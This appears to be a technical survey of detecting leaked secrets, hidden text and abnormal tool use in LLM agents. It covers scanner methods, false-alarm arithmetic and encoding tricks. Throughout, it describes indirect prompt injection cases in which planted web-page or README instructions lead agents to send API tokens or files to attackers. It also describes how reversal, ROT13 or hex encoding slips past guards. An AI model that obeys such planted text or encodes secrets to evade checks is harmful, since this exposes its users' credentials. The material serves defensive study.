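# Detecting leaked secrets, hidden Unicode text and abnormal tool use in LLM agents

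## Where the checks sit and what they can see

An LLM agent is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) in a loop so that the model can act as well as write. The program sends the model text, and the model returns either words for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as sending an email or fetching a page. The program runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. On a developer's machine, the functions can include shell commands and package installation, so a tool call there runs with the developer's authority, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out.

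Text that an agent reads during a task can steer it, and an attacker may have written that text. The attacker often wants a secret, which is a value that grants access, such as an API key, a password or a session token. Developers respond both by training models to resist and by placing checks in the software around the model. These checks include detectors for credentials in outgoing text, for invisible or disguised characters that carry hidden text, and for unusual patterns of tool use. They examine different evidence but sit in the same few places, and a check's location determines much of what it can catch.

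### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's context, which is all the text the model works from, still contains an API token from an earlier job. The agent has one tool that fetches pages and another that posts data to a web address. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes production agents that routinely hold API keys, database passwords and SSH identities in the same context as web pages, emails and tool outputs.

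A filter can first check the content that the agent program gathers, before the model receives it. This content includes the user's message, any notes saved from earlier sessions, any messages from other agents, and tool descriptions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which each tool provides a name, a description and a schema of its inputs (*TraceAegis*, 2025). Users seldom read the descriptions given to the model, and whoever runs a tool's server can change them after approval. The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore records a hash of each approved description, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the text changes. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced a wrapper that likewise pins the descriptions it receives on first use.

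The model now calls the fetching tool with the page's address as the argument, and a check can read that argument before the tool runs. The page comes back as a tool result, which is the next thing to inspect. It is also the most exposed, since anyone could have written the page. If all goes well, the model writes its summary, and a last check can read the reply before the user sees it. But if the page contains planted instructions, the model may instead call the posting tool with the token in the body of the message. A check on that call's arguments is then the last one that can stop the token before it leaves. The reply still needs its own check because it can also carry data out, for example inside a link.

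A tool call's arguments matter more than the tool's name. A list of permitted tools can't distinguish a harmless call that uses the posting tool to submit a weather report from a harmful one that submits the token. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a similar example from server management, where the command that sets how many copies of a service should run is routine unless the number is zero. Its gateway therefore sends the agent, user, tool and arguments together to a policy engine for a decision. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype reads generated text but not structured arguments, which they call a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls.

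### The integration layer

All these points lie in the integration layer, which is the software between a model and the outside world (gateways, tool clients, hooks, proxies). Inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it. The terms for this layer vary. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness middleware" for what sits between the model's context and the host's files, credentials and processes. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses "connector layers" and "integration boundaries". The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) instead describes an interface layer that filters inputs, a core layer that protects memory and tool invocation, and a runtime layer that monitors execution. A filter on web pages and a check on tool arguments fall into separate layers of that scheme, though both belong to the integration layer as defined above. A reader comparing sources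 therefore has to look at what each check reads rather than at the name of its layer.

Adding a check takes little work. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes two ways to do it without changing the model, the prompts or the tools. MCP traffic can go through a proxy, or the agent program can call the checking code before each tool runs.

The connection a check sits on determines what it can inspect. Some organisations route all traffic between their agents and the model provider through an LLM gateway or router. This router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the provider, so, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains, it holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output in plain text. That access also makes it an attractive target. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, captured traffic at such a gateway and notes that an action the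 agent takes without a matching model call shows up there only indirectly. On the tool side, Zhang and colleagues regard the point where the agent program dispatches tool calls as the natural place for enforcement, because every action that starts with the model passes through it. However, a hook there exposes only the proposed call, not what a launched process or a remote server does next. In the running example, a tool-side check can read the address and body of the post, but cannot detect where the receiving server forwards them.

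Within that range the evidence is text, arguments, order and timing. Order is useful when no single step looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a maintenance document that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's API credential, and whoever controls the domain can now read it. To catch this, a check has to record what the agent reads and compare it with what the agent sends. Their system does this, but it issued at least one denial in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, and rewriting a parameter got past the comparison.

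These checks cannot see the model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes to produce its next word. *PIShield* (2025) uses those numbers to detect planted instructions, and Chauhan and Revankar trained a similar probe to detect that a model is accessing a credential before it writes anything. They tested the probe on Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open-weight model since superseded. It separated attacks from harmless prompts far better than text matching did, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts against 8% for a plain substring search. These were laboratory tests in which the experimenters knew where the credentials were. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through an API don't have.

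Checks also cannot see the user's intent. They can read the user's words, but those rarely settle which later actions the user would accept. Agents normally send a token to the service that issued it, but sending the same token to an unknown address is a leak, and the two calls may differ in one argument. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads credentials from a configuration file while debugging and later includes them in an outgoing email. Each tool call in such a chain can match what the user asked for, and the fault is in the data passed as arguments.

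### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can type instructions to the model (direct prompt injection) or plant them in content the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). The agent may follow planted instructions as if its user had given them. The web page in the running example might contain an instruction for AI assistants to post any access token in view to a certain address. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the request for a summary. As a result, the agent cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions inside the data, which Qu and colleagues call attribution confusion. The attacker doesn't need access to the token or the posting tool, because the agent has both.

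Attacks that arrive through web pages can also arrive through tool descriptions, memory entries and messages from other agents, according to Han. Han tested agent messages in 900 runs, with three agent programs and five proprietary Chinese models, including deepseek-v4-pro and qwen3.8-max. The model carried out none of the malicious request in 50% of runs, and began but stopped on its own in 14%. In 9% it complied fully but the surrounding software blocked the action, and in 27% the attack succeeded. Han tuned the attack to produce a spread of outcomes, so the 27% is a poor guide to risk in real use. The software's block rate is more informative. For these agents and configurations, the software blocked 82 of the 325 runs in which the model fully complied, about a quarter.

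### Detecting, rewriting, blocking

Software can respond to a check's finding in several ways, which are easy to confuse. Detection alone produces a verdict or a score and changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish boundaries where their system can veto a call from those where it can only flag one for later inspection. According to Microsoft's documentation for one of its agent toolkits, the toolkit has detection mechanisms for nine of ten listed LLM risks, but for six of the ten the detection modules are not connected to the code that enforces policy.

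Rewriting changes the content and lets it through. The Trail of Bits wrapper can strip terminal control characters, which are codes that change how text appears on a screen. Software can also remove a token from a reply or add a warning to incoming text. One of the three agent programs in Han's study labelled messages from other agents as coming from an untrusted source. Attacks succeeded against it in 12% of runs, compared with 24% and 45% for the other two. In separate trials that varied only the labels, Han also found that they helped models recognise malicious content.

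Blocking stops the call or the message. A check can also hold an action for human approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents read and propose changes freely but requires approval for direct changes to production systems. The effect of a false alarm depends on which response is used. A logged false alarm takes up an analyst's time, while a false block breaks the user's task. When incoming text is blocked, the model never receives it, as Shire and Kim (2026) observe in *PIDS-Bench*.

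### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of real attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless event. An AUROC of 1 means that every attack scores above every harmless event, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

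A high AUROC is weak evidence that a detector will work well in use. It averages performance over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, and it holds only for the mix of events in the test. Shire and Kim trained a detector that reached 0.998 on test data resembling its training data. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in that data, but 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that concerned security, prompts or instructions. They built the second set to provoke errors, so 31% does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic, but an agent that serves software developers will receive plenty of such text. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem, because most of the wrongly flagged prompts scored near the top of the scale. The study also used a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and changes the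 attack to evade it, can push recall below any figure measured this way.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make a detector impractical. If a company's agents make 1,000,000 outgoing calls a day and 10 of those calls leak a secret, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch about 9 leaks and raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
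|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The detector raises about 1,009 alarms and 9 are real, fewer than one in a hundred. At five minutes an alarm, someone has to put in 84 hours of work a day to find them. If the software blocks instead, it breaks a thousand legitimate calls a day to stop nine leaks. The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and it follows from three quantities:

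precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, here 10 in a million. Raising recall to 100% would hardly help, because the detector would still find only 10 leaks among 1,010 alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, roughly a hundredth of its present value.

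Intrusion detectors had the same problem long before LLMs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, reproduces a later version of the calculation, with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and has a false-positive rate of 0.001%, only 66% of its alarms are real. At 0.1%, the rate in the example above, about 2% are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found the fallacy still present in intrusion-detection research two decades later.

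Prompt injection detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. The precision of Shire and Kim's best detector drops from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is. The leaks in the worked example are a hundred times rarer than that. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless calls. At that rate, a million harmless calls would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

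An operator can also raise the base rate by running the detector only on calls to unfamiliar addresses. If these make up 10,000 of the million calls and include all 10 leaks, the same detector gives 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones. This assumes the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, but it may be higher on the smaller set, since calls to new addresses are likely to look odd in other ways too. The detector would also miss any leak sent to a familiar address.

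## Recognising secrets by their form

A secret scanner reads text and reports values that look like credentials. Developers first used such scanners to find keys left in source code, and many of the same rules now run on agent traffic. In the running example, the scanner must find the API token in the posting tool's arguments before the tool sends it. It can do this in six ways, which differ mainly in what information it needs beforehand.

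### Prefixes and patterns

Many issuers start their keys with a fixed prefix. AWS access key identifiers often begin with AKIA, and SendGrid keys begin with SG and a dot. A regular expression, a compact description of a set of strings, can match the prefix and also specify which characters may follow and how many. The scanner needs one such rule per format, so it misses any credential whose format nobody has described, which includes most passwords and the keys of in-house services. Some rules catch these credentials by looking for a label such as "aws_secret" next to the value, but they fail once an agent copies the value without the label.

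A rule can also miss a key whose format it describes correctly, because it tests the neighbouring characters along with the key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake keys from a scanner's rules and put them in twelve settings, including a quoted assignment, a web address and a function call. The scanner, which Mishra wrote, recognised more than 99.7% of the keys in ten of the settings. When the key ended in a hyphen, the correct rule matched only 52%. A general check for random-looking strings caught another 23% but gave them a lower severity, and about a quarter went unreported. The affected rules required a word boundary after the key, and regular expressions recognise no boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark. If the last character of a SendGrid key is random, one key in 64 ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed all of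 those. Mishra's first repair fixed this problem but made two rules miss keys followed by a hyphen.

Gitleaks 8.21.2, a widely used open-source scanner, covered nine of the key types in the test. For six of them, its rules accepted only a short list of characters after the key. The list left out the comma, the closing bracket and the ampersand, so Gitleaks missed a key in a function call and a key in a web address with another parameter after it. Neighbouring characters did not affect TruffleHog 3.82.13, but it recognised only six of the ten key types when each key stood alone. It found AWS key identifiers only when the matching secret key was nearby, and an agent that leaks one value at a time may not supply both.

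### Checksums and internal structure

Some keys contain a checksum, a value computed from the rest of the key, so that a program can spot a mistyped key without contacting the issuer. A scanner that knows the calculation can repeat it and discard strings that have the right format but fail the check. Longer checksums rule out more false matches. Payment card numbers end in a single check digit (the Luhn check), so one random number in ten passes. GitHub's access tokens contain a 32-bit checksum, which a random string passes about once in four billion tries.

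A scanner can test other internal structure in the same way. A JSON Web Token (JWT), a common form of login token, consists of encoded segments that should decode to readable fields. Gitleaks rejects a JWT if its segments contain random characters. Rejecting these fakes is correct, but it lowered Gitleaks's recall by ten percentage points on one of Mishra's test sets, which counted them as secrets.

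Many formats have no checksum, and where one exists, the scanner must implement the issuer's method of computing it. A valid checksum also doesn't show that a key still works. If a character is lost or changed when a key leaks, the key fails the check, even though an attacker might be able to repair it.

### Comparison with known secrets

An organisation knows many of its own secrets because it issued them or stores them in a vault, so a scanner can search outgoing text for a list of those exact values. This works for secrets of any format, including passwords made of ordinary words. But the scanner misses any secret that is not on the list, such as a token that a user pasted into the chat or a customer's password in a retrieved document. It also misses listed secrets that have changed form, for instance through encoding (see the next section). Chauhan and Revankar found that, compared with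 exact matching, looser matching raised F1, a combined score for precision and recall, from 0.51 to 0.62, but also raised false alarms from 8% to 11%.

The list itself contains secrets, so an operator may prefer to store only hashes. A hash of a whole secret matches only if the scanner isolates the exact secret in the output. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) avoids this problem by hashing every run of eight consecutive characters in each secret and comparing these hashes with those of every eight-character run in the output. A 40-character key has 33 such runs, so a fragment is enough to raise an alarm.

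A thief who steals the hashes of such short runs can recover the runs by guessing. There are about 280 trillion runs of eight characters from an alphabet of 64, so a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second can try them all in about eight hours. Mixing a separate secret key into each hash prevents this unless the thief has that key too. Short runs can also match harmless text. If a database password contains the eight-letter word "password", every message with that word raises an alarm. In Tapwal and colleagues' own tests, the audit found nothing that their main detector had missed.

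### Entropy

Keys without a known format still tend to look random, and scanners measure this with Shannon entropy per character:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of the string that each distinct character makes up, and the sum runs over the distinct characters. A string of one repeated letter scores 0. A string of n characters scores highest when they are all different, since each p is then 1/n and the sum is log2 n. A 20-character string therefore cannot score above log2 20, about 4.3 bits, however it was generated. The alphabet also limits the score. A string of hexadecimal digits has only 16 possible characters, so it cannot exceed 4 bits at any length.

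| String | Length | Measured entropy (bits) | Highest possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sunshine" | 8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| "configurationManager" | 20 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Random key, 64-character alphabet | 20 | about 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Random key, 64-character alphabet | 40 | about 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Commit hash (hexadecimal) | 40 | about 3.7 | 4.0 |
| UUID with hyphens | 36 | about 3.7 | 4.1 |

No single threshold works for all of these strings. At 4.5 bits, a scanner flags the typical 40-character key but can never flag a 20-character one. At 3.5 bits, the value *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) uses to look for credentials in website code, it flags both keys but also the commit hash and the UUID. An agent that works on software constantly handles commit hashes, which identify versions of source code, and UUIDs, which label things like database records. Both look random because software generates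 them so that no two will coincide, but neither normally grants access to anything.

Neither "sunshine" nor a random eight-character password would trigger an alert at either threshold, because the entropy of an eight-character string cannot exceed 3 bits per character. A scanner could detect such a password only by matching it against known passwords or by finding a revealing label beside it. Scanners that filter pattern matches by entropy can also discard real secrets, and *AssetHarvester* (2024), a study of secrets and the systems they protect, reports that existing tools reject some secrets this way.

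The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so an alphabet written out once scores the maximum for its length. The entropy check in Mishra's scanner therefore flagged a constant that lists the characters allowed in web addresses. *Secrets That Survive Everything* reduces such errors by flagging a high-entropy value only if it has a name like "apiKey" or "clientSecret". Some keys have little besides their name to identify them. For example, a subscription key for Azure's API management service consists of 32 hexadecimal digits, exactly like a UUID without its hyphens.

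### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples what a leaked secret looks like in context, so it doesn't need a handwritten rule for each format. Tapwal and colleagues tested two classifiers that scan finished text. One combines many small decision trees that use measured features of the text, and the other labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as part of a secret or not. Both need training examples that resemble the traffic they will scan, and they can miss a credential that appears in an unfamiliar form or setting.

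The PRISM detector scores each token before releasing it, using both the form of the text and the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. When a model copies a key, it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step, whereas in ordinary writing several tokens are usually plausible. In the training runs, the normalised entropy of these predictions averaged 0.094 for outputs with a leak and 0.183 for clean ones. PRISM needs access to the token probabilities, which not every model provider supplies.

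A general-purpose LLM can do the same job without special training. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Claude Opus 4.7 found 166 of the 194 credentials on the study's list. That overstates its ability, because most of the list came from its own finds. GPT-5.5 checked the 247 candidates that Opus proposed and classified 207 as secrets. Sending suspected secrets to an outside model gives another company a copy of them. *SecretSifter* (2026), which describes a scanner for live web traffic, offers the alternative of running a model on the operator's own machine.

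### Asking the issuer

A scanner can also test a key by sending a harmless request to the service that issued it. This filters out expired keys and made-up examples in documentation, which inspecting the text cannot do reliably. The scanner has to know which service issued the key and be able to reach it, so it will miss keys for internal systems it cannot contact. A key that works only from certain network addresses will also look invalid if the scanner tests it from a different one.

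*Secrets That Survive Everything* rules out sending requests to test keys in security assessments, because these requests leave entries in the issuer's logs and can set off alerts. In agent traffic, they also delay every call the scanner is unsure about. Database credentials often include the server's address, so if the scanner tries whatever it finds, an attacker who controls the text can choose which machine it contacts. Even a successful test doesn't show that a key has leaked, because the agent may be using it as intended.

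### Precision and recall in practice

Most measurements of secret scanners come from source code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) found that GitHub's scanner had the highest precision of nine tools, at 75%, but a recall of only 6%. Gitleaks had the second-highest precision, at 46%, and five of the nine were below 7%. *AssetHarvester* attributes much of the low precision to generic patterns, which match anything of roughly the right shape. All these tools have changed since, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off between precision and recall than of how any one tool performs today.

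The choice of test material can reverse a ranking. Mishra's scanner was compared with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, and on Mishra's constructed examples it was the only one to raise false alarms. On 292,527 lines of real code it raised the fewest alarms, though all ten were false. Six of them came from a database address template in documentation. Much of its lead came from its own project's code, which contains many imitation keys that the scanner was set up to skip. In the three outside projects, it raised 10 alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

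*Secrets That Survive Everything* tested nine scanners on code from 113 websites of one organisation. The best, SecretSifter, written by the paper's first author, found 151 of the 194 listed credentials, and the worst found 2. All nine missed 27 of the credentials, which were found only by manual review.

Tapwal and colleagues studied the setting most like agent traffic. They ran 2,000 tasks through four small open-weight models in sequence (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all since superseded), with each model receiving the output of the earlier ones. The tasks included injected instructions and requests for credentials under various pretexts.

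| Detector | Recall | Tasks that still leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.2% |
| Presidio (built for personal data) | 5.4% | 65.8% |
| TruffleHog | 7.0% | 64.2% |
| detect-secrets (patterns and entropy) | 27.9% | 43.3% |
| Decision-tree classifier | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Token-labelling classifier | 56.2% | 15.0% |
| PRISM | 71.2% | 0.0% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. If 71.2% of tasks leak without a detector and none do with PRISM, PRISM should have changed at least 71.2% of the outputs, but the paper reports that it changed 10.7%. The paper also reports no false alarms for any method, although about 31% of the clean outputs scored above the level at which PRISM is supposed to halt. The tasks and credentials were also synthetic. The table is still some evidence that scanners built for source code miss most credentials in what agents write. The secrets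 averaged 12 to 24 characters and included passwords, and neither pattern matching nor entropy checks are well suited to detecting such secrets. The table is weak evidence for the exact rates and cannot show how many false alarms an operator should expect.

### Where the token can appear

If the agent in the running example leaks the token in its reply, the token appears in ordinary prose with no label, possibly followed by a comma or closing bracket. Comparing the reply with known secrets is the most dependable method in this case, because neighbouring characters don't affect the comparison.

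Like the posting tool, the fetching tool can leak the token. If the agent requests a page with the token as a parameter in the URL, the server receives the token. A check should split the URL into its parts, decode percent-encoded characters and test each value separately. Splitting the URL also avoids the fault in Gitleaks, because it removes any ampersand after the value.

Tool arguments usually arrive as JSON, a text format for nested data, and a field may hold a string that is itself JSON. Inside such a string, a backslash precedes each quotation mark, so the character after the token is a backslash. Gitleaks' list doesn't include the backslash either, so the version that Mishra tested would probably miss the token. A check can avoid this problem by unpacking each layer and scanning every string. It should also keep the field names, because a field called "password" may be the only sign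 that "sunshine" is a secret.

Copies of a pasted key can end up in places such as conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). Scanning a log afterwards cannot stop a leak, but it can show the operator which key to replace. The same is true of a scanner like SecretSifter, which inspects a copy of the traffic and leaves the original unchanged.

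Streaming makes detection harder because the software shows the reply in chunks while the model is still writing. If a secret is split across two chunks, a scanner that reads each chunk separately may recognise neither part. To prevent this, the software can join the chunks and hold back the last L − 1 characters, where L is the length of the longest secret. Any secret that is still incomplete then lies wholly within the held text. For secrets of up to 100 characters, the user sees the reply 99 characters late. Some secrets have no maximum length, and for those the software has to stop releasing text at the prefix and wait until the secret ends. Invisible characters, covered in a later section, can split a match in a similar way.

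### Redacting, blocking or asking

Redaction suits logs, where hardly anyone needs the secret itself. Kenney and colleagues recommend stripping authorisation headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses from logs, but keeping the record of the connection the agent used and the policy decision. In a reply, a false alarm hides a commit hash or an order number from the user. It can do more harm in a tool call. If the software replaces a database identifier with a placeholder while an agent is saving a configuration file, the call succeeds but the file is wrong.

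PRISM redacts text as it streams, masking single tokens at moderate risk and stopping the stream at high risk. If it masks only part of a key, it still outputs the remaining characters.

Blocking a call leaves no altered data behind, and the agent program can return the reason for the failure to the model. But blocking stops legitimate calls too, such as a login to the service that issued the token. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, defines a leak as exposure to a recipient that the package's stated function neither declares nor requires. To apply that definition, a scanner has to check where a value is being sent as well as its form.

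Asking the user can help because they may know whether the destination is right. The request should show the address and the kind of secret, without printing the secret again. Asking works only if alarms are rare. With a thousand false alarms a day, as in the earlier worked example, people would soon approve requests without reading them. Blocking therefore fits best when the match is exact and the destination is unfamiliar. A string that only looks random should be logged or, at most, raised with the user.

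These choices become easier if the model never holds the real key. Kenney and colleagues describe a product in which the agent names a connection and separate software adds the key to requests to one approved address. Code running in the agent's environment never found the key in their tests, but they ran only 16 and work for the vendor. In this setup, any real key in the model's text is a fault, so blocking it doesn't disrupt legitimate work.

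### The README study

A secret scanner detects leaked values, but not instructions to leak them. For *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), Kao, Li and colleagues collected 500 README files, the introductory documents of software projects, from public repositories in five programming languages. They edited copies of these files to include plausible setup steps that told an agent to send a private local file elsewhere. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, since superseded, sent the data in up to 85% of trials.

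They then ran the documents through all twelve scanners in LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, at default settings. Some documents were unaltered, some contained the planted instruction, and some only linked to it. Eight of the twelve scanners, including Secrets and Regex, detected none of the injected instructions. Secrets detects credentials, and the default rule in Regex matches one kind of access token. An instruction to upload a file normally contains neither. One sample instruction does include a password, but it is three letters long.

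The scanners that reacted also flagged harmless documents. BanCode, which blocks program code, flagged 90% of each kind of document, and PromptInjection, which is built to detect prompt injection, flagged 30% of each kind. Kao and colleagues also asked six LLMs whether each file was safe. GPT-4o flagged none of the unaltered files and 90% of those with a planted instruction, but only 30% when the instruction was behind a link. The paper rounds all these rates to the nearest 10 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

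The test covered incoming documents, so it does not measure how well Secrets would have caught outgoing data. In some of the attacks, even a scanner on the agent's tool calls would have missed the private data, because the data never passed through the model or the arguments of the call. The agent ran a file-copying command whose arguments named the file and the destination, and the copying program read the contents itself.

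## Secrets that leave in changed form or in pieces

A scanner can miss a secret even in the arguments of a tool call, because the model can rewrite it first. Suppose the web page in the running example tells the agent to post the token backwards. A search of the call for the original token then finds nothing, but the attacker can recover the token by reversing the string.

Encoding a secret can, in principle, get it past any check that reads content, because the check must recognise the secret in whatever form the model sends it. The attacker chooses that form through the planted instructions and can write them after the operator has installed the check. Even if the check covers many encodings, the attacker can choose one it doesn't cover. How well this works in practice depends on whether models follow instructions to encode a secret, whether they encode it accurately, and how many encodings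 a check can undo.

### Whether models encode accurately

Common encodings include Base64, which writes data using 64 characters, and hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from a set of 16. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A program applies these without error, but a language model has to produce the result token by token, and one wrong character can make a key useless.

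In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) asked GPT-4o, since superseded, to encode a test secret. The model encoded it correctly every time using reversal, ROT13, a three-place alphabet shift, Base64 and hexadecimal, but failed all ten attempts at Base32, a less common relative of Base64. The test secret, "SECRET_12345", was a common word followed by a run of digits, whereas real keys are usually longer and random.

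*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, used harder material. Its 1,700 strings included UUIDs, imitation access keys and long random sequences, and the models had to encode and decode them without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the tasks exactly right, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 65.8%. These figures cover both encoding and decoding, and most of the models were better at decoding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42% of random strings of about 130 characters, roughly the length of a login token. No model correctly encoded a private SSH key of about 1,700 characters.

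A short API key is therefore easier to leak this way than a long private key. A nearly correct copy can also expose a key. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when the benchmark accepted results at least 95% similar to the right answer. If one character of a 40-character key from a 64-character alphabet is wrong, the key has only 40 × 63 = 2,520 possible corrections.

A model's ability to encode or decode text also depends on how familiar the encoding is. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models failed to reason legibly in ROT13, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could. That task required whole encoded sentences, which is harder than copying a short token. For decoding, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that models handled only ciphers common in training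 data. This helps the defender somewhat, since the encodings a model handles best are also the ones an operator is most likely to anticipate.

An agent that can run code can use a program to encode a secret without mistakes. The limits on what models can encode unaided therefore offer little protection for coding agents, and newer models probably encode better than the ones in these tests.

### Whether models comply

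GPT-4o usually ignored instructions that openly asked for the secret. Rahman and Kim tried ten classes of planted instruction, 20 times each, and none worked. They then presented the same leak as a routine technical step, such as supplying a value that a request needed to be valid. Across eight versions, including an unchanged baseline, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and two versions succeeded every time. Small wording changes moved the success rate of a single version anywhere between 0% and 100%, so the averages are a poor guide to how often any other set of attacks would succeed.

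A model may be more willing to reveal a secret when asked for an encoded copy. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) describes models that refuse a direct request for the developer's system instructions but may disclose them when the request looks like a formatting task. Rahman and Kim's results are mixed. Without any guard, GPT-4o leaked the plain secret in 40% of trials, the reversed secret in 100%, and the secret with spaces between its characters in 25%.

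A policy in the agent's instructions helped only when it was very broad. Rahman and Kim told GPT-4o not to sign, encode, log, append or send the secret in any form, and leakage under the reworded attacks fell from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials. When they removed the catch-all and kept the list of forbidden acts, the secret leaked in 39 of 80 trials.

These rates are for the model accessed directly through its API. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials with similar pages. Rahman and Kim could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else in the product caused the difference.

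### A guard that undoes encodings

In the main experiment, the agent had the secret and a rule that allowed sending it to only one trusted host. The agent read a web page and then took a single action. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret when the page contained the attack but not when the page was clean.

Their simplest guard searched each outgoing call for the literal secret and blocked any call that would send it to a host other than the trusted one. It cannot miss a plain copy, because it checks for exactly what the experiment counts as a leak. The more informative test used altered copies, with 20 trials for each form.

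| Form of the secret | No guard | Literal matching | Normalising guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Average of these six | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 (held out) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three-place shift (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
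| Base32 (held out) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the held-out three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Literal matching stopped 8 of 68 leaks, and those 8 were all plain copies. The normalising guard removed separators and undid reversal, Base64 and hexadecimal before looking for the secret. It stopped every leak in the forms it was built for, but none when Rahman and Kim tried three encodings they had not prepared it for.

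The guard missed every leak that GPT-4o produced. The two zeros arose because the model couldn't write base32 and didn't carry out the three-place shift during the attack, although it could do the shift when asked directly. The 33.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of unfamiliar encodings that a guard will miss.

A guard could easily have closed this gap by trying all 25 alphabet shifts, which include both ROT13 and the three-place shift. It could also check chains of standard encodings. Ten decoders applied up to three times in a row give 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 combinations, which a computer can try quickly on a short argument. The extra decoding rarely causes false alarms if the guard is looking for a long, known secret, because a chance match is very unlikely, but it causes more if the guard is looking for anything shaped like a key.

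Private encodings are much harder to check for. If the attacker replaces each letter using a made-up alphabet, there are about 4 × 10^26 alphabets to try. A model may make mistakes with an unfamiliar alphabet, but an agent that can run code can avoid them by having a program do the encoding, so the argument against reading content to find leaks is strongest for those agents.

Other text checks miss different kinds of altered secrets. Reversing a key or encoding it in ROT13, which swaps letters one for one, doesn't change its entropy score, but encoding it in hexadecimal can lower the score below a threshold that the original key exceeded. A looser comparison might also have caught Rahman and Kim's ROT13 leak, since ROT13 doesn't change digits or punctuation and half of "SECRET_12345" leaked unchanged.

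Chauhan and Revankar compared several text checks on held-out prompts for Qwen-2.5 7B, using AUROC to measure how often each check ranked attacks above harmless prompts. Searching for the exact secret scored 0.73, and fuzzy matching, which tolerates some differences, scored 0.80. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text, scored 0.85, and comparing meaning scored 0.90. Looser checks did better, but none came close to separating the two groups perfectly.

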